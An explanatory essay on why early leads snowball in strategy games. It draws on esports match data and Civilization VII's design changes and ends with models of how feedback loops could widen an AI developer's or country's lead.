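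On a graph of one player's lead over the other, the line for a sprint between unequal runners climbs steadily towards the faster runner's side, because being ahead doesn't make a runner faster. In the children's card game War, which is all luck and has no positive feedback, the line can hover around zero for hours. If positive feedback starts too early, the line wavers briefly and then shoots to one side, so the game is fair but very short. In Adams's ideal game, the line stays near the middle for a long time and then gradually moves to one side, preferably the better player's.

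The graph shows when somebody wins, but the players often know the result much earlier. Adams thinks a game should end soon after a lead becomes commanding, and he counts Monopoly's failure to do so among its few faults. Once the winner is clear, bankrupting everyone else usually takes another half an hour or more, which he calls the losers' "slow slide into oblivion".

This period can last much longer in a 4X game. Maher calls it "the long anticlimax". It begins once a player has become stronger than the biggest rival, or than all the rivals together, and is fairly sure of winning. The interesting decisions are over, but hundreds of routine ones remain. A player who wants to conquer the world still has to fight a series of wars that are already as good as won, and may end up searching the map for one last enemy city on a remote island. *Strategy games that built to climactic endings* (2010),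 a blog post about the problem, calls this stage "mopping up", and adds that in a single-player game it is usually the human who has run away with the lead. (The weakness of computer opponents has a lot to do with that.)

The computer opponent can also be the one that gains a decisive lead. PCGamesN, a games site that interviewed several strategy designers in 2021, noted that an opponent left to grow undisturbed can be too powerful to deal with by the time the player finds it. William Dyce, the lead designer of *Humankind*, a historical 4X game, told the site that the "economic snowball" was "pretty endemic" to turn-based strategy games.

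In *Civilization VII Dev Diary #1*, Firaxis creative director Ed Beach writes that when his team listed the faults of *Civilization VI*, a recurring complaint was that the late game wasn't much fun. *Civilization VII* divides a campaign into separate Ages partly for this reason. Beach names snowballing as one cause, because when a player is far ahead or far behind, their choices have little effect on the outcome.

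Beach also reports that more than half of the people who played *Civilization VI* never finished a single campaign. He doesn't claim that they stopped because they had already won or lost, and he lists tedious management as another cause. In the first few hours a player looks after a few cities and a small army, but later there are dozens of cities and dozens of units to move one by one. In an interview reported in *Firaxis' big swing with Civilization VII* (Kerr, 2024), he gave pacing as the main reason. A campaign takes 15 to 20 hours, and the list of tasks in each turn keeps growing. He also said that players enjoy the first 50 turns, when they explore the map and meet their neighbours, so much that many would rather start a new campaign than finish the old one.

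The figure doesn't distinguish between these causes. It counts someone who bought the game in a sale and played it for one evening, but not an expert who finished one campaign years ago and has abandoned every winning position since. Snowballing and tedium also tend to occur together, because a large empire both makes a player sure of winning and takes a long time to manage. A player who quits on turn 200 with 30 cities may be bored because the win is certain, because managing the cities is tedious, or for both reasons.

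Beach's remark about competitive players is better evidence. Each civilization in *Civilization VI* has its own abilities, units and buildings, which make it especially strong in a particular period. Beach reports that competitive players rarely pick one whose strengths come late, because by then somebody has usually built an insurmountable lead. He gives no statistics, and some late abilities may just be weak. But people who play to win put up with tedium, so their reluctance suggests that an advantage is worth much more on turn 30 than on turn 200.

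## Is it the lead that wins, or the better player?

Players who take an early lead in a strategy game usually go on to win. Snowballing is one explanation, but a good player would also tend to lead early and win in a game where a lead didn't help anyone get further ahead. For example, a strong basketball team is often ahead at half-time and at the end, although its lead doesn't help it score.

### Two explanations for the same win rate

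If two equally good players play a best-of-three match and one round has no effect on the next, whoever wins the first round wins the match 75% of the time, because they need to win only one more round while their opponent needs to win two.

If one player is better, with an 80% chance of winning any round, the winner of the first round now wins 84% of matches. There is still no feedback, but the first-round winner is usually the better player.

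In the last case, the players are equally good again, but the winner of each round gets better equipment and so has an 80% chance of winning the next. The winner of the first round again wins 84% of matches. Someone who knew only who won the first round and who won the match couldn't tell whether skill or feedback was responsible.

To find out, the organisers could award the first round by coin toss. In the match between unequal players, the better player would win 96% of the time after receiving the free round and the weaker player 36%, so the recipient would win 66% of the time on average. In the match with feedback, the recipient would still win 84% of the time.

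| | Winner of the first round wins the match | Player given the first round by coin toss wins the match |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players, no feedback | 75% | 75% |
| Unequal players, no feedback | 84% | 66% |
| Equal players, feedback | 84% | 84% |

### Early leads in match data

*League of Legends* and *Dota 2* are real-time games in which two teams of five fight until one destroys the other's main building. Both have a clear feedback loop. *Collective Intelligence Outperforms Individual Talent* (2025) explains that in *League of Legends*, players earn gold steadily and earn more by killing enemy characters and destroying towers. They spend it on items that strengthen their characters, which helps the team reach its next objective.

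Huang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *How Gold to Make the Golden Snitch*, estimated how much wealth helps in a fight, using 7,046 professional games of *League of Legends* and 7,230 of *Dota 2*. They treated each minute as a round and fitted a formula for the richer team's chance of winning a fight between the teams:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−θd))

Here d is the richer team's lead as a fraction of the poorer team's wealth, and θ measures how strongly that lead affects the chance of winning a fight. The estimated θ is 9.41 for *League of Legends* and 5.85 for *Dota 2*, so a team that is 10% richer wins about 72% of fights in *League of Legends* and 64% in *Dota 2*. A 20% lead raises those shares to about 87% and 76%. The winners of a fight also earn more than the losers, so the team that gets ahead early is likely to get further ahead.

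These figures probably overstate the effect of wealth. In the full formula, which also includes skill, a team that is 10% more skilled is equal in a fight to one that is 10% richer. But Huang and colleagues had to assume that all teams were equally skilled, because ratings change often and are almost impossible to collect. A better team tends to be richer and would also fight better with the same equipment, so the formula attributes both advantages to its wealth.

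Players' records could help separate the effect of a lead from the effect of skill. *Real-time eSports Match Result Prediction* (2017) uses data from 78,362 *Dota 2* matches between highly skilled players, 20,631 of them with gold figures for every minute. It predicts the winner from both the players' match histories and the state of the game. Researchers could use data like these to measure how much a gold lead improves the prediction once the histories are known, though a match history is an imperfect guide to how well someone is playing that day.

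Matches also differ in how long their outcome stays uncertain. *Win Prediction in Esports* (2017) covers 1,933 games of *Dota 2*, including 113 professional ones, and looks at predictions made after 20 minutes, about halfway through an average game. Earlier research found that long matches are harder to predict at every stage. This is partly a selection effect, since a match is more likely to last long if neither team builds a commanding lead.

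Even economic data can contain information about skill. *SC2EGSet* (2022), which presents a collection of *StarCraft II* tournament games, includes an attempt to predict the winner from each player's economy alone. But the economic measures included the ratio of enemy resources destroyed to resources lost, which depends on how well a player fights.

### Equal teams, lucky starts and rule changes

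One way to separate skill from feedback is to compare only evenly matched opponents. *What a Shorter Contest Really Costs* (Parshakov, 2026) did something similar for *Counter-Strike*, a shooting game in which two teams of five play many short rounds. Teams buy weapons with money earned in earlier rounds, so winning one round helps pay for the next. The data cover 72,576 professional games from 2022 to 2025, each played on a single map.

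Parshakov sorted the games into 40 bands by the teams' pre-game strength and measured how much the scores varied within each band. Under the old rules, the first half of a game always lasted 15 rounds. The variance in first-half scores was about twice what it would be if rounds were independent, so lopsided scores were more common. He estimated the correlation between rounds at 0.074, so 15 rounds provide about as much information about the teams as 7.35 independent rounds would.

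He attributes this correlation to money, which is plausible, but unmeasured differences in skill would produce the same pattern. A team that is unusually good on one map, or having a bad day, may win more or fewer rounds than its general rating suggests. His statistical model doesn't include money, and it gives a team the same chance of winning every round in a half. The money loop may therefore account for only part of the correlation.

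In Parshakov's data, ratings were also weak predictors of a single game between professionals. Together with the map and the side on which a team started, they explained only about 5 or 6% of the variation in the first-half margin. The lower-ranked team won about 40% of games. At this level, "the better team won" is a weak explanation for any particular result, although the ratings are an imperfect measure of which team is better.

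*Counter-Strike* also has something close to a random early advantage. Each half opens with a pistol round, before anyone can afford better weapons. The timing of a single headshot can decide this round, so when teams are evenly matched, the winner depends partly on luck. If the winners then did much better in the following rounds, that would be good evidence of feedback. The evidence would still be imperfect, because teams that are better with pistols may also be better with rifles.

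Rule changes provide another test, because the same people play before and after. In September 2023, professional *Counter-Strike* went from 30 rounds per game to 24. Parshakov measured how closely first-half margins followed differences in team strength, and calculated that the shorter format alone should weaken this relationship by about 5%. It weakened by 10% over the whole period, which is statistically compatible with his prediction, but by 35% in the ten months around the change. A new version of the game changed the weapons, movement and economy at the same time, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

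An earlier change affected the money loop more directly. Valve, the game's publisher, reports that teams could afford a full set of equipment in 73.3% of non-pistol rounds after 2019, compared with 67.4% before. This should have made an early loss easier to recover from. Comparing how often pistol-round winners won the half before and after 2019 would test feedback more directly than the change in the number of rounds does.

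Researchers have used rule changes in this way to study other parts of a game. *Heterogeneous Effects of Software Patches in a Multiplayer Online Battle Arena Game* (2021) estimates how *League of Legends* updates that strengthened or weakened particular characters affected teams' chances of winning. The same method would suit an update that changed how much gold a team receives for a kill.

### Computer opponents in 4X games

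The difference in skill is often much larger in single-player 4X games, where a person plays against the computer. Stephen Muray, a designer of the space-empire game *Stellaris*, told PCGamesN that computer opponents often can't keep up with a highly skilled player's growth. The developers of *Humankind* were working on both possible causes of runaway leads, adjusting the economy to limit snowballing and improving the computer opponents so they could keep up.

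Developers also give computer opponents bonuses to compensate for their weak play. At the highest difficulty in *Civilization VI*, computer opponents start with extra settlers and soldiers, and their cities produce more. Experienced players often win anyway. An early lead can't explain these victories, because the human started behind. The human has to overtake them by choosing better sites for cities, planning better and losing fewer soldiers. After that, the same growth loops help the human, and the lead can become enormous.

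Someone who has won many games by overtaking computer opponents that began with a head start may overestimate how hard it is to catch a leader. Those opponents fail to recover partly because they have fewer cities, but also because they play badly, which is how they lost their head start. A human as skilled as the leader might recover from the same position.

Games between copies of one program avoid this problem. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran 194 games of *Civilization V* in which the computer players from a community-made version of the game played one another. All the players had the same skill, although they led different civilizations from different starting positions. The games helped train statistical models that estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn. The same games could also show how much an early lead is worth between equally skilled players.

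Chen and colleagues analysed 551 games, including games with language models. Most or all had eight players. The player with the best estimated chances over the course of the game won almost three-quarters of them, and another player won the remaining 146 (26.5%). These figures don't measure the value of an early lead, because the calculation gives more weight to later turns, when the eventual winner is easier to recognise.

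The kind of lead also matters. The game's score predicted who would win by conquest reasonably well, but it predicted science, culture and diplomatic victories poorly. A player with the largest empire can lose to a rival with a smaller one who is about to launch a spacecraft.

### Language models playing *Civilization*

In *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (June 2026), Liam Wilkinson described a game of *Civilization VI* in which an AI agent lost from a leading position. Wilkinson, who builds AI systems for governments, had connected a language model to the game through software tools. The model received information as text, and only on request.

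By the middle of the game, the agent had the strongest trade network and allies on every border, and was close to a diplomatic victory. But it hadn't noticed that French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. When it did, it had no peaceful way to stop France, so it built two nuclear devices and destroyed Toulouse on turn 305. France won anyway, by a different route from the one the agent was trying to block.

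This is an anecdote about one game, and the agent's difficulty in seeing the board makes it a poor guide to how a human leader would lose. *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) later studied the same weakness in 23 games played by models from four families, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It is separate from the *Civilization V* project of the same name. The agents won only three games, all through science and in the easiest scenario, where computer opponents receive no bonuses.

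The agents were instructed to check every rival's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but they did so only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of them, the agent never checked during those last 20 turns. In the other 12, it checked and still lost, so checking might not have prevented the eight defeats either.

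The agents also often failed to carry out their plans. Depending on the model, they scored between 48% and 66% for following through within ten turns on commitments such as founding a city, with half credit for partial completion. Some of the missed commitments may have been sensible changes of plan. The study had so few games, and no simple scripted player using the same tools for comparison, that it can't rank the models or show which weakness lost them the most games.

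Chen and colleagues gave language models an easier job in *Civilization V*. The models chose the overall strategy, technologies and policies, while the game's program moved the units and managed the details. In 307 games with seven models, none consistently did better than the program's own strategist. The best model was rated 1,503, compared with 1,500 for that strategist, and three others were close enough that the differences could be chance.

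A player that chose technologies and policies at random, with most other strategic settings fixed, scored 1,339. On the Elo scale used in chess, that gap means the program's normal strategist would finish ahead of this player about 72% of the time. Good strategic choices helped, even though the same program carried out both players' choices. The models in both projects date from 2025 and early 2026, so newer ones may play better.

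## How do game designers hold a leader back?

In professional American football, winning teams earn more money, which they could use to hire the best young players and keep winning. To limit this snowballing, the National Football League holds a draft in which teams take turns choosing new players and the worst team chooses first. Adams gives the draft as an example of negative feedback that keeps positive feedback in check. Strategy games have similar rules, called catch-up mechanics, that help players who are behind or burden the leader.

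### Costs that rise with size

*Civilization IV* (2005) makes players pay for expansion. Every city costs gold each turn. This upkeep rises with the city's distance from the capital and with the number of cities in the empire, so each new city also raises the upkeep of the existing ones.

Suppose every city earns 12 gold a turn and pays 1 gold for each city in the empire (these numbers are invented). Four cities earn 48 gold and pay 16, which leaves 32. Six cities leave 36, but a seventh lowers the total to 35, so the player should stop at six. Later, the player can build courthouses, which halve a city's upkeep. With one in every city, the best number of cities rises to 12, so the rule delays expansion more than it prevents it.

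In *Stellaris*, a larger empire needs more research for each new technology. If doubling an empire's size doubled its research output but raised the research needed for each technology by 30%, it would gain technologies about 54% faster rather than twice as fast. This is like lowering p in the growth laws, so a leader's percentage advantage tends to shrink even if nobody overtakes it.

Penalties like these depend on an empire's size, not on whether it is ahead. Two equally large rivals both incur them, while a player who leads with a small, efficient empire is barely affected.

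### Help for players who are behind

Other rules depend on a player's position. In *Mario Kart*, according to *Slippery Slope and Perpetual Comeback*, a driver in last place can get a shell that homes in on the leader, while the leader gets only weak items. In *Advance Wars: Dual Strike*, a turn-based war game, each side can use a powerful attack once a meter is full, and the meter fills twice as fast for a player who is under attack.

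*Civilization IV* has a gentler mechanism than the shell in *Mario Kart*, which can change who is in first place. A technology takes less research if other civilizations that the player has met already know it. This helps players who are behind catch up, but it can't put them ahead of the leader, because a technology that nobody else has gets no discount.

### Rivals who unite against the leader

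Players can also hold a leader back without any special rule. Suppose Anna has 110 soldiers, while Ben and Carl have 100 each. If Ben and Carl attack together, they win under Lanchester's square law with about 84 soldiers left each. But Carl does better if Ben attacks alone and loses, because Carl can then beat Anna's 46 survivors and keep 89 soldiers, with no rival remaining. Ben has the same reason to want Carl to go first, and if both wait, Anna's lead keeps growing.

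Some games solve this problem by making the coalition partly automatic. In *Europa Universalis IV*, where each player governs a country from the 15th century to the early 19th, conquest alarms other countries, especially those nearby. Countries alarmed enough can join a coalition, and anyone who attacks one member has to fight them all. The alarm fades over the years, so a patient conqueror can take a few provinces, wait, and take a few more.

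*Total War: Shogun 2*, set in 16th-century Japan, has a more drastic rule called Realm Divide. When the player's clan becomes famous enough or captures Kyoto, the shogun declares it an enemy. Its relations with the other clans then get worse every turn, until almost all of them are at war with it. An experienced player can prepare by stopping just short of the threshold to save money and train armies before taking the next province.

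### Limits on what the winner can take

A designer can also make each victory worth less. Chess does this by removing captured pieces from the game, whereas shogi lets the capturing player use them. *World in Conflict*, a real-time strategy game, refunds the cost of destroyed units after a delay. If Anna's 110 soldiers destroyed Ben's 100 under such a rule, and both players spent their refunds on new soldiers, they would be back at 110 against 100. Anna would have gained only the time to take ground before Ben rebuilt his army.

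Professional football limits how much of an advantage a team can buy. Adams mentions a cap on each team's total salaries and a maximum of 53 players during the regular season. The richest team can still earn more than the others, but it can't spend all of the extra money on players.

Some feedback loops don't need to be limited. Adams once led the design of *Genesis: The Hand of God*, an unpublished game in which players were gods who drew power from their worshippers. Worshippers in wet places supplied the power to make rain. Rain made the land wetter, which gave the player more of that power. The designers left this loop alone because too much rain would have drowned the player's own people, and because the loop gave no direct advantage over an opponent.

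### Late shocks

In *Stellaris*, a powerful invader, such as a swarm from outside the galaxy, appears late in the game and threatens a dominant empire when its neighbours no longer can. But if the invader arrives among the weaker empires, it may destroy them first and leave the leader further ahead.

Even a shock that hurts the leader may set it back only temporarily. Suppose a leader's gap over the next player grows by 10% a turn, and a disaster cuts it in half. The gap is back to its old size after about seven turns. If the gap grows by only 1% a turn, the recovery takes about 70 turns. To have a lasting effect, the shock has to come shortly before the game ends, happen repeatedly, or damage the feedback loop that made the lead grow.

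### *Civilization VII*'s Ages

Firaxis tried to build repeated interruptions into *Civilization VII* (2025) by dividing each campaign into three Ages: Antiquity, Exploration and Modern. Beach estimated that each Age would last about 150 to 200 turns at standard speed. All players move to the next Age at the same time, however far behind they are, and when the game was first released they also had to choose a new civilization at each transition. A player who had led Egypt in Antiquity might lead the Abbasids or Mongolia in Exploration.

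| | What happened at an Age transition in the original design |
|---|---|
| Carried over | Settlements, the leader and the leader's attributes, wonders, army commanders with their experience, some social policies |
| Weakened | Most buildings from the previous Age |
| Started afresh | Civilization, technologies, civics (social and political advances), objectives |

The new technologies did much to hold the leader back, because a player who had learned everything in Antiquity and one who had fallen far behind both began Exploration at the start of a new list. But the player with more settlements could usually get through the new list faster, so part of the old lead soon returned.

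Another rule gave the more successful players an extra advantage. Each Age had four series of objectives, called Legacy Paths: scientific, military, cultural and economic. Players who completed these objectives earned points to spend on bonuses in the next Age. Beach wanted the transitions between Ages to give struggling players a way back while still rewarding good play. These aims conflict, because a larger reward for the leader makes it harder for anyone else to catch up.

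The Antiquity and Exploration Ages each ended with a Crisis, which got worse in stages and forced every player to adopt harmful policies. Beach presented it as a challenge and a climax for everyone, not as a penalty for the leader.

Firaxis introduced Ages to limit snowballing and help more players finish a campaign. Ages also dealt with civilizations whose strengths came too late to matter. Each civilization now belonged to one Age and had all its special abilities from the start of that Age.

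Before the release, Beach said he was getting many more reports of people playing to the end, according to GamesRadar+'s *Civ 7 director thought the new Ages system might not work*. These came from Firaxis' own designers and testers, whose job was to play the game, so they are weak evidence about customers. He also credited Ages mainly with reducing how much a player has to manage, so even a large rise in finished campaigns wouldn't show that leads had become easier to overturn.

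### How players received Ages

Many players disliked the new system. Strauss Zelnick, the head of Firaxis' parent company Take-Two, later admitted that "we got it wrong" with the game. The best-documented complaint was about changing civilizations. PC Gamer's *Civilization 7 players can once again play as a single civilization* reported in February 2026 that Firaxis had "heard loud and clear" that many players found this hard to accept. Beach told Press Start, in the interview *Civilization 7*, that within three or four months of release the studio could see a group who had been "left behind" and still wanted to play one civilization throughout.

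Firaxis's rule is that a sequel should be one-third new, one-third improved and one-third unchanged. Beach acknowledged that the team had broken this rule and underestimated how strongly players identified with a single civilization, according to CivFanatics' *Civilization VII Devs Detail Massive "Test of Time" Update* (2026). The backlash is therefore poor evidence that players objected to losing part of a lead, because even a player in last place could resent losing Rome after spending four hours building it.

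Players also found the transitions abrupt, and Firaxis' *Update 1.2.3* (2025) softened them in July. It added a new default setting called Continuity and named the original rules Regroup. Under Continuity, military units stay in place and are upgraded for the new Age. Ships and siege weapons survive the move from Antiquity to Exploration, and settlers and merchants survive every transition. The update also let old buildings keep their full basic output, but they still lose bonuses from neighbouring tiles.

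These changes made the transition less effective at holding leaders back, but they also gave players a reason to keep building until the end of an Age. In the forum thread *Civilization VII Update 1.2.3* (2025), one player was delighted that an ancient navy had become a much better investment and that cities had something useful to produce in the last turns. Under the old rules, players had less reason to invest in anything they knew the coming reset would take away.

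In August, Firaxis' *Update 1.2.4 Patch 1* (2025) made it easier to choose between Continuity and Regroup. In the same announcement, Beach said the studio was testing a harsher third setting, provisionally named Collapse, which it might release if it proved fun. In the thread *Civilization VII Update 1.2.4* (2025), one player hoped that harsher transitions would finally stop snowballing and leave empty land for the next Age, while another thought Firaxis should make transitions more bearable.

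### The *Test of Time* update

The largest revision came in May 2026. Firaxis' *Update 1.4.0*, also called *Test of Time*, let players keep one civilization for the whole campaign, but it had its full set of special abilities in only one Age.

The update also replaced Legacy Paths. Kiera Boyle, a designer at Firaxis, thought they "felt mandatory to complete in order to keep your momentum", and admits in *Test of Time Dev Diary* that she reloaded saved games to finish one. The new objectives, called Triumphs, are optional, and the standard set has 30 in each Age. After a transition, every player chooses three bonuses. Five are always available, and completing the harder Triumphs unlocks others. Success in one Age therefore widens a player's choice of bonuses but no longer increases the number they receive.

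Some of the other changes made growth harder. Exceeding a civilization's settlement limit makes all its settlements unhappy, and the update removed the maximum on this penalty. A settlement with 10 points of unhappiness now loses 50% of its output, except food, up from 20%. Firaxis also removed almost all the automatic increases in output that came with new technologies, which weakened the loop from research to production.

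But one of the update's stated goals was to "enable snowballing through smart decision-making" rather than by collecting as many bonuses as possible. The update also let several civilizations and leaders keep their special bonuses from captured settlements after a transition, which made early conquest more valuable for them.

The new victory rules were designed to end one-sided games sooner. Players collect separate points for military, cultural and economic success from Antiquity onwards. A player wins in one of these fields by reaching a certain multiple of the second-placed player's score, and this multiple falls as the game goes on.

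| Stage of the campaign | Lead needed over second place |
|---|---|
| Exploration, 50–80% complete | 6 times the score |
| Exploration, 80%, to Modern, 20% | 4 times |
| Modern, 20–40% | 3 times |
| Modern, 40–60% | 2 times |
| Modern, 60–80% | 1.5 times |
| Modern, 80–100% | 1.25 times |

A player who leads a rival by 220 points to 100 can't win at the start of the Modern Age, but can win later without increasing that ratio. If both scores double, the ratio is still 2.2, which is enough to win once the Age is 40% complete.

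Reaching the required lead starts a five-turn countdown, which pauses if the ratio falls below the threshold. Because the rule compares first place with second, the other players can delay defeat by weakening the leader or helping the runner-up. A scientific victory, by contrast, goes to the first player to earn 100 points in a space race and then keep a launch pad working for five turns, whatever the others' scores are. If nobody has won when the Modern Age ends, tiebreakers decide the winner.

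In September 2026, Firaxis began letting Civilization VII players stay out of an ally's war by giving the ally influence, the game's diplomatic currency. It also announced a fourth Age in its update notes, *문명 VII 게임 업데이트* (Firaxis, 2026). The new Age will be a free addition in 2027, according to Wagner's *Firaxis Lays Out Earthrise Addon and Plans for Civilization VII's Future* (2026). Firaxis scheduled another update for the week of 9 November that, according to Stone's *Today in Gaming News* (2026), would let players return captured settlements to their founders in exchange for better relations. A coalition could then reverse a conquest instead of dividing the captured settlements among its members.

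Later that month, Take-Two laid off about 60 people at Firaxis, around a third of the staff. It announced no change to the game's update schedule, according to Infobae's *'Civilization VII' queda bajo presión tras 60 despidos en Firaxis* (2026).

### Goals that size doesn't settle

Size matters less if the largest empire isn't necessarily the closest to winning. In the *Colonization* games, each player runs a colony and tries to be the first to become independent. A large colony has an advantage in wars against other colonies, but it has more trouble building the public support it needs to declare independence and is harder to defend when the home country attacks.

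In *Fixing the 4X end-game boringness by simulating legibility* (2017), Kaj Sotala suggests changing the victory conditions during a game and credits Kalle Viiri with the following example. In ancient times a ruler had good reason to fear conquest, so players would concentrate on armies and territory. As technology advanced, conquest would gradually stop being useful, and trade and citizens' quality of life would matter more. An early conqueror would have a head start in adapting, but might eventually lose to a small country with happier people.

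Sotala also wanted to preserve uncertainty. In a typical 4X game, players know very little at first, but later they know the map and their rivals so well that they only have to carry out a plan. He borrowed the idea of legibility from *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how governments used censuses, standard measures and family names to find out what was in their countries.

In the game he imagines, the player at first knows only the average harvest, so every city produces the same amount. A new technology then gives each city its own soil and terrain, and reveals them to the player. A site that had looked excellent might turn out to be terrible, and the player would have to revise old plans. Each such technology would let the player see more of the country and give them new decisions to make.

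This could make the late game more interesting without making it any closer. Sotala says that better information would make a realm more powerful, and the player ahead in research would probably get it first, which would create another positive feedback loop. A large empire would also have more cities, and so more chances to discover a good one. The changing goals would do more to limit snowballing, at least until players learned the rules well enough to prepare for the modern goals from the first turn.

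*Test of Time* moved *Civilization VII* away from this idea. Points earned in Antiquity now count towards the final victory, whereas players previously had to commit to a path to victory in the Modern Age.

### What brakes cost

Players adapt to any rule that punishes being ahead. *Slippery Slope and Perpetual Comeback* mentions that *Mario Kart* drivers may avoid first place for most of a race. Holding back can be the best strategy if leading draws attacks and only the final position counts.

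*Puzzle Fighter*, a game of falling coloured blocks, makes small attacks unwise for a similar reason. Each player breaks blocks to drop others on the opponent's side, and a player whose side fills up loses. But the victim can soon use most of the new blocks as ammunition, and blocks do more damage if they break near the top, so a player who is almost defeated is the most dangerous. The best strategy is to save up for one huge attack and follow it immediately with another. Sirlin admires this because the result stays uncertain to the end. Realm Divide encourages a similar strategy in a 4X game, since players build up their strength quietly and then take many provinces at once.

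Negative feedback can also make a game longer without changing who wins. If a gap of 10 points grows by 10% a turn, it reaches 100 points in about 24 turns. Negative feedback that slows this growth to 6% delays that until about turn 40. The same player still wins, but the others play about 15 more turns from behind. If the feedback is stronger than the growth, the gap shrinks, and there may never be a winner.

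Adams warns that too much negative feedback can produce a stalemate or make the lead swing back and forth. He thinks this suits party games, where everyone gets a turn in the lead and chance mostly decides the winner, but poorly rewards players who have planned carefully for 15 hours.

Holding a leader back can feel unfair, particularly when players discover a hidden method. Chance can set back a leader, as a bad roll does in Monopoly, but it can just as easily hurt someone who is behind. A designer could load the dice against the leader, but Adams advises that "you'd better not tell them about it". Role-playing games often make enemies stronger as the player's character improves, so each fight stays about equally difficult. This prevents boredom but also cancels much of the benefit of a better sword.

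LeBlanc's rules and the card game War both suggest that a competitive game needs positive feedback unless something else ends the game. Designers therefore have to let a lead grow large enough to decide the game, but not so early that the remaining play is pointless.

One solution is to let players win without destroying the opponent. In Sirlin's variant *Chess 2*, a player can win by moving the king across the middle of the board, so a losing player isn't stuck for long in a hopeless position. In fighting games such as *Soul Calibur*, a player who is nearly beaten still has a real chance, because pushing the opponent out of the ring wins at once. *Civilization VII*'s falling thresholds are closer to the *Chess 2* rule. They spare a dominant player many turns of finishing off beaten opponents, but a weak player who falls behind in Antiquity may just lose sooner.

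## What could make an AI lead feed on itself?

Three feedback loops could widen an AI developer's or a country's lead. Better AI systems can speed up AI research, widespread use can supply data for training better systems, and revenue can pay for more computing power. These loops resemble the ones in a 4X game, where science, cities and production all help increase one another. Unlike a player, who can look up what a university yields, economists have to estimate how strong each AI loop is.

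### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains why it might not. Better AI does better research, but discoveries get harder to make as the easy ones run out. Progress accelerates only if AI's research ability improves fast enough to outweigh that growing difficulty.

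Cunningham and colleagues measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model of a given ability needs less computing power to train. By 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text took about 700 times less training time. The key figure for the loop is the percentage by which new improvements speed up when efficiency rises by 1% and outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers, stay the same. It plays the same role as p in the growth laws, so progress accelerates by itself only if this figure is above 1.

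Past discoveries affect how hard the next ones are. AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce better AI, which can do more of the research. With a fixed number of human researchers, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last only if the contributions from these two effects add up to more than 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, past discoveries contribute well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. Suppose that in AI they contribute 0.4 and better AI contributes 0.5 (these numbers are invented). The total is 0.9, so if the first doubling takes a year, the eleventh takes two years. If better AI contributes 0.7 instead, the total is 1.1 and the eleventh takes six months.

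This condition doesn't require AI to do all the research. Partial automation could be enough to accelerate research, provided the problems don't get harder too fast. If they do, even complete automation might not accelerate it.

An acceleration can also be short. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduces that stage's computing needs to zero, the total only halves. Cunningham and colleagues think such short accelerations are likely, with the biggest gains where results are easy to check. One of their examples is the kernel, a low-level program that runs calculations on a chip. If a kernel is already 50% efficient, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

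Experiments need computing power too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A thousand AI researchers with good ideas would still have to wait for chips to test those ideas.

Even a lasting acceleration in AI progress might be limited to some kinds of work. AI could become superb at mathematics, coding and optimising algorithms, where a program can check the answer, but improve much more slowly at work that is harder to check. A developer with such an AI would be far ahead in AI research without a similar lead in the wider economy.

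### Data and money

In the data loop, a company whose systems do more real work for users learns more about where those systems fail, and can use this to train better ones, which then attract more work. Nobody outside the companies knows how strong this loop is, because the companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used for initial training gives a one-time boost, but that companies can keep producing data for later training, perhaps with AI doing much of the work.

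The money loop is easier to see. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys chips for training, experiments and running AIs that do research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening within individual companies. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their spending, so the loop depends heavily on what investors expect. A company that looks likely to win can raise money for chips long before revenue from its customers covers the cost.

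Feedback loops that are each too weak to make growth accelerate by itself can do so together. In the full model, this happens if the loops' strengths add up to more than 1. For example, the research loop might have a strength of 0.5, revenue spent on training and data 0.4, and revenue spent on computing power for research 0.2, for a total of 1.1. The economic loops take longer to work, because a company has to sell its product and build data centres before it can use the extra computing power.

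### RAND's model of two blocs

These loops make AI grow faster, but a lead widens only if the leader benefits more than the follower. Sytsma (2026) models this in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't imply that the leader could dominate the world by force.

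The model has two blocs of countries and follows the gaps between them:

dQ/dt = φ + a·Q + β·min(D, H)

dD/dt = ξ + b·D + ρ·Q − τ·max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + c·H + μ·Y

Here Q is the leader's advantage in AI quality, D in how widely its economy uses AI, H in hardware, and Y in income. These letters are simpler than Sytsma's. Each advantage is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are level and 4.6 means the leader has 100 times as much.

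The terms φ, ξ and ψ give the leader a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. From then on, a, b and c determine whether each gap grows or shrinks on its own. If a is −0.14, copying halves the quality gap in about five years. If a is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up.

The other terms connect the gaps. β is how much a bloc learns from using AI, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and μ is how much extra income goes into hardware. The term τ limits a bloc that wants to use more AI than its hardware can run. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, Y is Q + D. If hardware is scarce, H replaces D.

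If a is positive, the gap widens, which Sytsma calls the intelligence-explosion pathway. The gap can also widen when a, b and c are all negative, even though every advantage would then fade if left alone.

When hardware is plentiful, this happens if βρ is greater than ab. Suppose a is −0.15 and b is −0.2, so ab is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, βρ is 0.04, and the leader gains more from using and improving its AI than it loses to copying. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

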